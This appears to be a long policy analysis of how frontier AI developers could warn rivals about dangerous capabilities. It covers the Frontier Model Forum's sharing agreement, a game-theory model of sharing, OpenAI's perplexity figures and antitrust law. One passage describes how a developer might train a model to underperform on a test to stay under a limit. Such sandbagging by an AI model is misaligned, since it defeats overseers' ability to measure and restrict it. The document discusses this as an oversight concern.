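Company B's decision is the most important of these. If everyone in government follows the correct procedure but B launches without testing, the public gets a dangerous model anyway. The number of people told matters because a team could get a perfect score on the other three measures by telling everybody.

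To add some commercial pressure, the organisers could run the exercise with eight groups and pay the company teams in four of them. Each of these teams would share a $10,000 prize, less $500 for every day its launch slipped. With 12 players in each group, this would take 96 people, fewer than RAND recruited for Viral Uplift.

An exercise with eight groups could detect only a very large effect. If all four unpaid groups gave a warning by day 4 and none of the paid groups did, a split that extreme would arise by chance about one time in 35. If one paid group also gave a warning by then, the chance would be about one in seven, which is too high to support a conclusion. Even a clear result would show only that money can delay a warning, not how long an executive would wait with $300 million at stake. If the prize made no difference, the organisers still couldn't rule out an effect from real revenue.

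Part of the exercise can use the real warning line. Someone from each real developer could ring the number the company would use for a warning and give a harmless code phrase. The testing centre's director would agree to this beforehand, but its duty staff would not know about it. The organisers would time how long an official with the authority to act took to ring back. They would repeat the test at 6 p.m. on a Friday, about the time the government's letter reached Anthropic in June.

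## What competing developers tell one another

In the exercise, Company A could reach Company B only through a facilitator. Real developers can share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members signed a voluntary agreement to do so in March 2025. Setting up such a channel had been part of the Forum's mandate since it launched in July 2023. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, experts and lawyers from member companies spent about a year deciding what companies could tell one another and what legal protection they would need.

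The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could undermine a model's safety, security or intended function. Jailbreaks are one example, so the method that Amazon's researchers used on Fable 5 would qualify.
- **Threats** are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. Members can share who might be responsible and how they operate.
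- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as helping to make a biological weapon, hacking, or acting autonomously.

The virus finding is a capability of concern, so Company A could tell Company B about it. But as the Forum describes the agreement, it allows but doesn't require members to share such findings, and the Forum mentions no deadline. A member that finds a dangerous capability and doesn't share it breaks only whatever promises it has made elsewhere, such as those Anthropic made in its 2025 safety policy.

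The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine purposes for which members may use the information they receive. The right-hand column gives invented examples of what Company B could do if it learned of the virus finding.

| Permitted use | What Company B could do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Build a profile of users who might be seeking help with this laboratory step |
| Safe development of models | Train its own model to refuse questions about the step |
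| Incident response | Plan what to do if somebody gets the instructions anyway |
| Model evaluations | Repeat the trial with its own model |
| Safeguards | Block known tricks for getting past the refusals |
| Safety research | Study why models teach manual skills so well |
| Safety guidance | Add the skill to its internal list of capability thresholds |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Flag accounts that keep asking about the step |
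| Vulnerability assessments | Check whether a thief could copy its model |

Company B could not use the finding to design a product or choose a launch date. That rule is hard to enforce, because an executive who has heard that a rival's model is unusually good at teaching laboratory work can't forget it when setting the research budget. The Forum tries to limit this problem by bringing together the teams that work directly on the risks. It also says that its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. In its public statements, the Forum doesn't explain how they do so or what happens to a member that misuses a finding.

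### Members and outsiders

The May brief listed Amazon and Meta among the Frontier Model Forum's six members, but in August the Forum's homepage showed only the four founders: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The homepage list isn't labeled as complete, so it is weak evidence that Amazon and Meta have left.

xAI, Nvidia and all the Chinese developers are missing from both lists. Most models from Chinese developers are open-weight, so nobody can withdraw them once people have downloaded them. A warning before release would therefore be especially valuable to those developers, but the Forum gives its members no way to send one.

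The Forum said in February 2026 that it intended to try sharing with other leading AI companies, and in May it still described this as a plan. It also wanted to explore sharing with governments.

### What members have shared

Before the agreement, the Forum had helped researchers at one company notify their counterparts at others about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users.

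In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum announced in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had "successfully shared the covered information". Read literally, this includes information about capabilities of concern, but the examples given are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks, and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the channel to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts that could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose. In May, the Forum said the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but did not describe any.

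None of these accounts describes a warning from one member to another about what an unreleased model could do. The latest update listed on the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page is the May brief. A confidential warning might leave no public trace, so a member may have sent one without any record of it appearing. Still, the Forum could mention collections of jailbreaks without revealing any jailbreak, and it could likewise mention warnings about capabilities without revealing their details.

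The channel's use against model copying is better documented. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to catch users, especially in China, who were copying their models, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The copying is done by distillation, which means training a new model on an older one's answers, at a fraction of the usual cost. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

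One source said US officials estimate that copying costs Silicon Valley developers billions of dollars in profit a year. When one company identifies a copier, all of them can protect their revenue, so each has a good reason to share what it finds. A company usually gets no such benefit from warning others about its own model.

The closest example of a capability warning between rivals may have come through Project Glasswing. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the partners that used Mythos Preview before the announcement, they learned what a competitor's model could do before the public did. But Anthropic chose them because they run or build widely used software, and OpenAI and Meta were not launch partners.

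### Commercial reasons for silence

A rival that receives a warning learns that the capability is achievable, so spending money to pursue it becomes less risky. In the virus example, a model that teaches laboratory technique so well could be valuable to a biotechnology company training new staff, so Company B might conclude from the warning that such a model would sell.

A useful warning may also have to reveal part of the test method. If Company A doesn't say what tools and extra training it gave its model for the trial, Company B may test its own model badly and conclude that it is safe. But those details may also show B how to get more out of its own model.

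Delay can be the largest cost. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus by the blogger thezvi, puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. If holding back a new model for 30 days reduced revenue by 5% over that time, the company would lose about $274 million. It would still owe around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of those agreements.

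If Company A warned Company B but launched on schedule anyway, and somebody later used A's model to make a weapon, the warning would show that A had known about the danger. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors it could be sued over harm caused by its models. Company B could no longer claim ignorance once it had read the warning, so its lawyers might prefer that it not receive one. After the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both companies might also worry about what the government would do if it learned of the warning.

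Anthropic has had another possible reason to stay silent since its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). In a later post, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi argued that securities law might be stopping the company from publishing technical figures. A quiet period after the listing, when a company limits its public statements, runs until 14 December. Investors can also sue over omissions from a prospectus, so publishing a new figure would invite them to ask why the prospectus left it out.

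This reading of the law comes from a blogger, thezvi, who wasn't sure how serious the risk was. Microsoft, which is also listed, published a comparable figure in November. The quiet period also hasn't kept Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, from writing about danger in general. *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models* (Faridi, 2026) reports that by 1 December he had published an essay calling this the most treacherous stretch of AI development. If thezvi is right, the problem is limited to specific figures released soon after a listing. His argument also concerns publication, and a confidential message to a rival might raise different legal questions.

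### A game of sharing and silence

A simple game shows how these drawbacks could keep both companies from sharing, and when they might share anyway. All the numbers are invented. In each round, Company A and Company B each make one finding and decide whether to share it. Sharing lowers the sender's payoff by 2 and raises the other company's by 3.

| | B shares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | Both gain 1 | A loses 2, B gains 3 |
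| **A stays silent** | A gains 3, B loses 2 | Neither gains anything |

Whatever B does, A gets 2 more by staying silent than by sharing, and the same is true for B. If they play only once, both stay silent and get nothing, although each would have gained 1 if both had shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Playing repeatedly can change the result. Suppose each company shares until the other stays silent, and then never shares again. A company that stays silent gains 3 once and nothing afterwards, while a company that keeps sharing gains 1 every round. If a company values each round half as much as the one before, sharing is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2, so it does better to stay silent. If it values each round at 80% of the one before, sharing is worth 5, so it does better to share.

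Sharing and withholding are equally good when each company values the next round at two-thirds of the present one. In general, this break-even point is the sender's loss from sharing divided by the other company's gain. If limits on use cut the loss from 2 to 0.5, the break-even point falls to one-sixth, and even impatient companies would share. This is a good argument for rules like the Forum's nine permitted uses. However, those rules mainly stop a rival from exploiting the finding. They don't shorten a delayed launch or protect the sender from a lawsuit, so the loss could fall by much less.

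The calculation assumes that each company always knows when the other has kept something back. In practice, a company that keeps something back looks the same as one with nothing to report. The table gives the break-even point if a company detects its rival's withholding only some of the time.

| Cost of sharing | Always notices | Notices half the time | Notices a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
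| 2 | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 29% | 44% |

Developers could make silence easier to notice by exchanging test reports on a fixed schedule, even when the tests find nothing.

The companies are also equals in the game. In practice, a leading developer will usually discover capabilities first, so it will send more warnings than it receives. If the other company has something to share in only half of the rounds, the leader loses 2 in every round by sharing and gains 3 in half of them. It loses an average of 0.5 per round, so sharing isn't worthwhile however patient the leader is. If sharing lost it only 0.5 each round, it would gain an average of 1.

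Some developers also own part of their rivals. WLRN reported that Anthropic's prospectus included plans to sell shares privately to companies such as Google and Microsoft. A shareholder benefits when a warning helps the company it has invested in, but a 10% stake would recover only 0.3 of the 2 units the shareholder loses by giving the warning.

Another omission is the possibility of false warnings. A developer could exaggerate a danger to make a rival postpone a launch, and a rival that suspected this could ignore a real danger. Repeating the developer's test helps the rival check the warning only if the rival has a model with the same ability.

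Sharing is hardest to sustain when companies think the competition may soon be over. If there is a 40% chance in each round that one company will pull so far ahead that it no longer needs the others, each company can value the next round at no more than 60% of the present one, which is less than the two-thirds needed to sustain sharing. OpenAI's chief scientist has warned that AI could greatly speed up its own development as soon as 2027. By thezvi's account, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve such a speed-up. Companies that expect this speed-up also expect more dangerous findings, but they have less reason to share them.

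Neither developer's payoff includes the benefit to hospitals or the public, so staying silent can be best for both and still be much worse for everyone else.

### The talks of September 2026

Unnamed sources told The Information that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing an industry standards body before Amodei called in September 2026 for AI companies to "pace the frontier" (*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*). He meant slowing development enough for safety measures and independent testing to keep up.

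Days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the three companies had been talking about safety for several weeks. He said OpenAI did not think they needed a waiver from competition law. The talks appeared to be about cooperating on safety, with no broader agreement to slow or stop development, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Asianet Newsable.

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027 without government oversight. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The body is modelled on FINRA, through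 which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Its standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors.

All of this comes from unnamed sources, and in December it was unclear whether the plan was on schedule. Common testing standards would make warnings more useful, because a company could tell what a rival's result meant for its own model. Pistillo and Stix had wanted a shared map of precursors for the same reason. But the reported plan doesn't include warning other companies about a dangerous capability before an incident occurs. It also doesn't specify how the body would punish a company that broke its rules. Bill Gates said in December that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

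### OpenAI's pretraining figures

On 22 November, OpenAI published figures that developers usually guard as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The figures measure the results of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the industry's need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

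Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. Its logarithm is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a log perplexity of 0. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that OpenAI associated with each score. The middle column converts each score into the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

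| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | At least 45% | Major new abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet known; OpenAI expects further new abilities |

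The last row is a public warning about precursors. OpenAI does not know which abilities will appear in that range and may not be testing for them. A rival with a similar score would learn that it should test more widely, but not what to look for. The warning would not help Company B, which needs to know about one laboratory step.

A model can also become more dangerous without its score changing. According to thezvi, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, because most of the progress in between came from later stages of training. OpenAI also admits that its sample of code is small.

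Comparing scores between companies is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens with an average score of 0.8, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average score of 1.0. Both totals are 200, so the models predict the file equally well, even though the first has a lower, seemingly better average. Dividing the total by the number of bytes would make the comparison fair, as long as both companies used the same file.

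Microsoft could compare its model directly because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the result, said this was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He called Microsoft's access to the test a special case.

As in the repeated game, one company accepted a disadvantage and another responded in kind. But OpenAI may have given away little by publishing its figures, because they showed that its progress had accelerated steeply in 2026. A company that was falling behind would give away more. thezvi urged Anthropic and Google to release their own figures. Nathan Calvin, whom he quotes, argued that OpenAI's decision proved such figures couldn't be very commercially sensitive, but it proves only that one company in a strong position thought publishing was worth the disadvantage.

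Pachocki also proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. They might do this, for example, by finding a successor to the systems that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Altman endorsed the idea. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should begin, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The essay announced no agreement between companies, and the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, not his proposed limit, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

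A common limit could greatly reduce the commercial risk of sending a warning. If Company B had to stop at the same point as Company A, A would not lose its customers by admitting that its model was dangerous. This matters for Anthropic, whose prospectus led thezvi to conclude that it would not slow down alone. The prospectus says that Amodei's call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

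But a limit would also give developers a reason to make their models look worse. A company close to the limit could choose a harder sample of text, or train the model to predict the sample badly, and report a higher score than the model's true one. Rivals would need somebody independent to choose the sample and run the test on the actual model. Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to developers, and Altman has backed the idea. Those evaluators could run the tests if every developer near the limit gave them access.

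## Competition law and the proposed exemption

The common limit Pachocki proposed would be an agreement among competitors about how far to develop their products. US competition (antitrust) law is much stricter about such agreements than about a private warning of a dangerous test result. Public debate about an antitrust exemption for AI has mostly concerned these agreements, but lawyers' caution affects the warnings too.

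### Three messages between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. It applies only when two or more parties have made an agreement, which can be unwritten and even unspoken. A developer that decides on its own to hold back a dangerous model doesn't break this rule.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal in themselves, or "per se". These include agreements between rivals to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. A plaintiff only has to prove that the companies made the agreement, and the companies can't defend it by showing that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". Here the plaintiff must show that the agreement harmed competition, for example by raising prices or slowing innovation. The companies can reply that it also made the market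 work better, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

Sharing information with competitors can expose companies to antitrust liability in two ways. The exchange may itself weaken competition, as when rivals tell each other their future prices and each then sees less need to cut its own. It may also be evidence of a secret agreement. Courts usually judge an exchange by its effects, but if they infer from it that the companies agreed on prices or output, they can treat that agreement as illegal regardless of its effects. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses, and the Justice Department can prosecute the worst agreements as crimes.

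Suppose that Company A is considering three messages to Company B.

The first is "our model passed this cyber test", where passing means that the model broke into a simulated network. This describes a danger and helps B test its own model, but proposes nothing. A court would judge it by its effects, and a plaintiff would struggle to show that any were harmful. Some risk remains because the abilities of an unreleased product are commercially sensitive. A legal analysis on Mondaq treats discussions of model capabilities as legally riskier than exchanges about particular attacks or vulnerabilities. The risk grows if A includes details that B doesn't need for its tests.

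The second message, "we release in March", reveals a commercial plan. B could use it to choose its own launch date, and A might be hoping for that. If B then moved its launch, anyone trying to prove that the two had coordinated could use the message as evidence. A would have a better justification for sharing the date if B needed it to protect people. Google and Microsoft, for example, compete with Anthropic but also maintain software that its models could attack.

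In the third message, "let us both wait until June", A invites B to agree that neither will sell a product for a time. If B accepts, a court could treat the agreement as a limit on output, which is illegal in itself. Even if B refuses, A may face legal action, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, has brought cases over invitations that a rival never accepted.

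A safety motive is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the Court would not consider whether competition itself was bad for the public. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) said this decision arguably stops courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent even a coordinated pause that the developers could verify. The companies would have a better chance if the delay were a necessary part of a legitimate joint project, such as a shared test that both models had to finish first, because courts generally judge restrictions of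 that kind by their effects.

In recent rulings, much has depended on what information rivals exchanged. In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casino-hotels had used shared software to fix room rates. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the court relied on allegations that the hotels gave the software current, non-public prices and occupancy figures and largely followed its recommendations. A capability warning is also non-public information from a competitor, but it contains no prices, and B can decide for itself how to respond.

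### A lawsuit over slowing down

A case filed on 18 September 2026 may test how little it takes to make an agreement under competition law. Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of other subscribers. They claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three companies publicly supported it, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The plaintiffs accept that any of the companies may slow down alone but object to them doing it together, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

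Public support for an idea is weak evidence of an agreement, especially when nobody has specified a model, a date or how much to slow down. The plaintiffs also have to show they lost something. Another federal judge recently dismissed a claim that Google's search deals had held back innovation, because the consumers bringing it had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. Subscribers who say they would have had better chatbots could face the same difficulty.

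The case was still pending in November, when the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That procedural decision is weak evidence of who will win. But the plaintiffs sued within six days of the essay, so a company can't assume it is safe from lawsuits just because government officials approve of its purpose.

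### European law

Article 101 of the EU treaty bans "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so the European Commission can act against rivals that coordinate without a formal agreement. In March 2026, the acting head of the Commission's competition department, discussing pricing software, said that showing concerted practices or an exchange of information was enough, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026).

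The first message should be fairly safe in Europe too, because a warning about hacking is very different from an exchange of prices. The second is riskier there than in the United States. EU courts presume that a company which learns of a rival's plans and stays in the market takes those plans into account. If Company B received a launch date it did not want, it would be wise to object in writing. The third message would probably be unlawful unless the companies could show that the delay benefited consumers, that it was necessary for that benefit, and that enough competition remained.

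Companies that exchange information through an intermediary can still break competition law. Britain's competition authority is investigating whether large hotel chains shared information through a common data provider. The Frontier Model Forum or a government clearinghouse could remove sensitive details before passing on a warning, but the companies would still be responsible for any agreement they reached through the intermediary.

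### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies once had similar worries about sharing information on cyberattacks with competitors. On 10 April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC tried to settle the matter with a joint statement that antitrust law was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The statement covered technical information, such as the signs of a particular attack and ways to block it, but not exchanges about prices, costs, customers or business strategy.

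The statement could reassure companies about the two agencies, but not about lawsuits from private plaintiffs or the states. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which became law in December 2015. Under the act, companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging certain information, or helping one another, for cybersecurity purposes. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article by supporters of similar protection for AI, suggests that the act may have changed little about what was legal but made companies far more certain of it.

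The act might protect Company A if it told B about a software flaw that its model had found. It is less clear that the act would protect A for telling B that the model is good at finding flaws, and it would not cover the virus finding. The act also expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November and early in 2026 extended it, but only to 30 September 2026. A company that wants to rely on it has to check whether Congress has renewed it again.

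Companies also had general guidance until December 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on how they judged collaborations between competitors. The guidelines were of limited use to the leading AI developers because the main safe zone covered only collaborations with a combined market share of 20% or less, but they also explained how the agencies would assess collaborations outside it. The agencies were working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and RAND was among several organisations that asked them to address AI security in it.

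A company can ask for advice on a specific plan through a business review letter from the Justice Department or an advisory opinion from the FTC. Just Security points out that these often take months, which is too long if a rival is about to release a dangerous model. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the damages that companies can owe over joint research if they notify the government of it. It works best for formal projects with a written contract, which an engineer who has just found something alarming and wants to call a counterpart at another company does not have.

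### What the Forum's members felt unable to discuss

In a written statement to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026, Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

In spoken testimony that Just Security quotes, he said Forum members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law to even have a conversation" about identifying distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

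These remarks are good evidence that the law was affecting the companies' behaviour, since Meserole was describing his own members. But the remarks are about copying, and he did not say that antitrust law had stopped anyone from warning a rival about a dangerous capability. In his written statement, he cited the Forum's agreement as a way to share findings about such capabilities.

The difference makes legal sense because companies trying to counter distillation might agree to cut off the same customers. That could look like a boycott, and courts treat some boycotts as illegal in themselves. A warning doesn't require the company that receives it to act jointly with the sender.

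### The July 2026 bill, clause by clause

On 23 July 2026, two senators and two representatives introduced a bill to deal with these worries. The senators were Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, Indiana Republican. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* begins by defining six kinds of "covered" risk. It covers the potential for an AI system to:

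- fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, including by distillation, or be developed or used by them, in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantially help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health
- substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down
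- improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the dangers above
- be open to unauthorised access that would create such a risk or benefit one of the four countries.

The definition applies during development and testing, so it includes unreleased models. Because it refers to a system's potential, it should also include many precursor capabilities. The virus finding would fit the second category. The definition excludes political manipulation, which O'Brien and colleagues included in their system, unless it leads to one of the listed dangers.

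The next clause lets companies exchange information or assistance about a covered risk if they act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with that risk. An insubstantial part of what they do may serve another purpose. A capability warning should pass this test easily, because it usually costs the sender money. Sharing information about copiers could be harder to defend, because it also protects each company's revenue.

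Another clause lets companies agree to delay or limit the release, development, training or testing of AI, if their only purpose is to reduce a covered risk. They must first send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. They don't need the department's approval and don't have to wait for a reply. The clause sets no limit on how long a delay may last. As worded, it appears to let companies negotiate an agreement before sending the notice, as long as they send it before the delay begins.

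A company that receives information is protected only if it uses the information for security and has reasonable internal controls against other uses. Company B's safety team could use the virus finding to design a trial, but B would lose its protection if its sales team used the finding to plan a product. Company A would keep its protection even if B misused the finding, which is sensible because A can't supervise B's staff.

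A company that is sued has the burden of proving that it more likely than not acted in good faith and only for the purpose the bill allows. This makes it harder to disguise a cartel as a safety project. But a company might have to hand over documents and pay lawyers for years before it could prove its case, so the bill would not remove the cost of being sued.

The bill states that the clause on exchanging information doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts, or exchanges about prices or costs. The bill could usefully add release dates to this list, since a company might otherwise argue that they are safety information. It could also extend the list to the clause on joint delays, which the list doesn't cover now. A joint delay that kept a smaller company out of the market would still not qualify for the exemption if the participants intended that result, but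 the bill could rule it out directly.

The government could not release notices of a joint delay under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Justice Department could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction, a court order to stop the companies. This confidentiality protects trade secrets, but it could also keep a warning from officials who could act on it. Suppose Companies A and B agreed to delay their models because of the virus finding and described it in their notice. The department's antitrust lawyers could probably consult a biologist about whether the delay made sense, but they could not give the notice to health officials to help them prepare a response. Congress could fix this by letting the department share notices with CAISI and the agencies responsible for dealing with the danger.

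The final clause would let the attorney general seek an injunction against a delay if the companies failed to prove their good faith and purpose, or if the delay was likely to increase covered risks overall. The second condition might apply if American companies stopped work while a less careful foreign developer overtook them. An administration that simply disliked slowdowns might also invoke it, though it would have to convince a judge.

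The supporters' summary is narrower than the bill. The summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, from Senator Adam Schiff's office, mainly describes Chinese distillation, and its list of what companies could do includes only sharing information and assistance. It mentions the notice required for "any coordinated action", but doesn't explain that companies could agree to delay a product, which is the most controversial thing the bill would allow.

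| Message | Current US law | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model passed this cyber test" | Courts would judge it by its effects, and the risk is low. | The bill protects A if its purpose is safety, and B if B also controls how its staff use the result. |
| "We release in March" | Courts would probably judge it by its effects, but it could be evidence of collusion. | The bill protects it only if B needs the date to reduce a covered risk. |
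| "Let us both wait until June" | If B agrees, a court could find the agreement illegal in itself. | The bill protects the agreement if reducing a covered risk is its only purpose and the companies notify the Justice Department before the delay starts. A court could still stop it. |

The bill would make the most difference to the third message. For the first message, it would mainly replace a good legal argument with a clearer one. It would not protect any of the three messages from EU law, export controls or a lawsuit over harm caused by a model.

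### Whether the exemption is in the defence bill

Supporters tried to pass the exemption by attaching it to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow version in the bill earlier in 2026. But House and Senate negotiators can drop a measure when they combine their chambers' versions of the bill.

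As of 4 December, the negotiators had not released the final text, though people familiar with the talks expected it within days. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* listed three measures on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment that the leaders had approved for the package. The antitrust exemption was not among them. It may still have been in the package, since the report was about chips, but it had not been publicly confirmed.

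If the exemption is left out, the separate bill will lapse with this Congress in January. Schiff may find the bill easier to reintroduce under his party's new majorities. But the incoming Democratic chairs have promised to investigate technology companies, according to Lau and colleagues, and may be reluctant to begin by exempting some of the largest from antitrust law.

### The dispute over a waiver

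In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He wanted officials to mediate the talks or at least make them possible. OpenAI's Lehane saw no need for a waiver. The two positions are compatible if Lehane meant talks about tests and safeguards while Amodei meant talks that could lead to slower development. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

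The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption while also lobbying for regulation. He feared that the regulations would keep out new competitors while the exemption let the established companies cooperate. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. His objection is strongest against an agreed slowdown combined with expensive licensing rules. It is weak against a rule allowing one company to warn another about a test result, because that rule would not make it harder for anyone to enter the market.

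Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety. He offered a meeting to any leading developer with a concern and cited the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a possible model. A meeting could help a company with a particular plan, but it would not bind a private plaintiff or Woodward's successor. The president had already nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division.

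Their predecessors under President Biden reached similar conclusions. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws could deal with dangerous products and that AI was not exempt from them. Jonathan Kanter, who had led the antitrust division, said that companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". He also said that legitimate collaboration on safety needed no exemption, because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

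Officials from both parties think the law allows genuine safety work, which is reassuring for developers. But none of them said exactly what a company may tell a rival. An official example of a lawful warning would make it much easier for an in-house lawyer to approve one.

Smaller companies worried about who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that rules for such an important technology "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". Lawmakers were similarly concerned about strengthening the largest firms, according to a summary on PYMNTS. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, went further and called the request for an exemption a ruse.

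Gomez's concern is reasonable, because a few leading developers could agree on a safety standard that only they could afford to meet. The bill would let companies of any size share information, including startups outside the Frontier Model Forum, but it would not require the large developers to include them. Cohere would gain nothing if Anthropic warned OpenAI and Google about a danger and left Cohere out. Congress could reduce this risk by protecting an exchange only if the companies also gave the safety information to a public body that could pass it to other developers.

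The bill's supporters reply that guidance is too weak because it can't stop private lawsuits. They also argue that Congress needed to act on cybersecurity even after the agencies had issued a statement, and that AI is moving too quickly to wait. Google, the health sector's association for sharing threat information and several AI policy groups have endorsed the bill. So has the Law Reform Institute, whose members wrote the Just Security article and advised the sponsors. Google has some commercial interest in the bill, since it is a defendant in the slowdown case and a victim of distillation.

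Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. One thought guidance would be easier to change as the technology developed. Another pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. The Chamber published the answers without names or a count, so they show the range of professional opinion more than its exact balance. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thought existing law left more room for joint safety work than the debate suggested.

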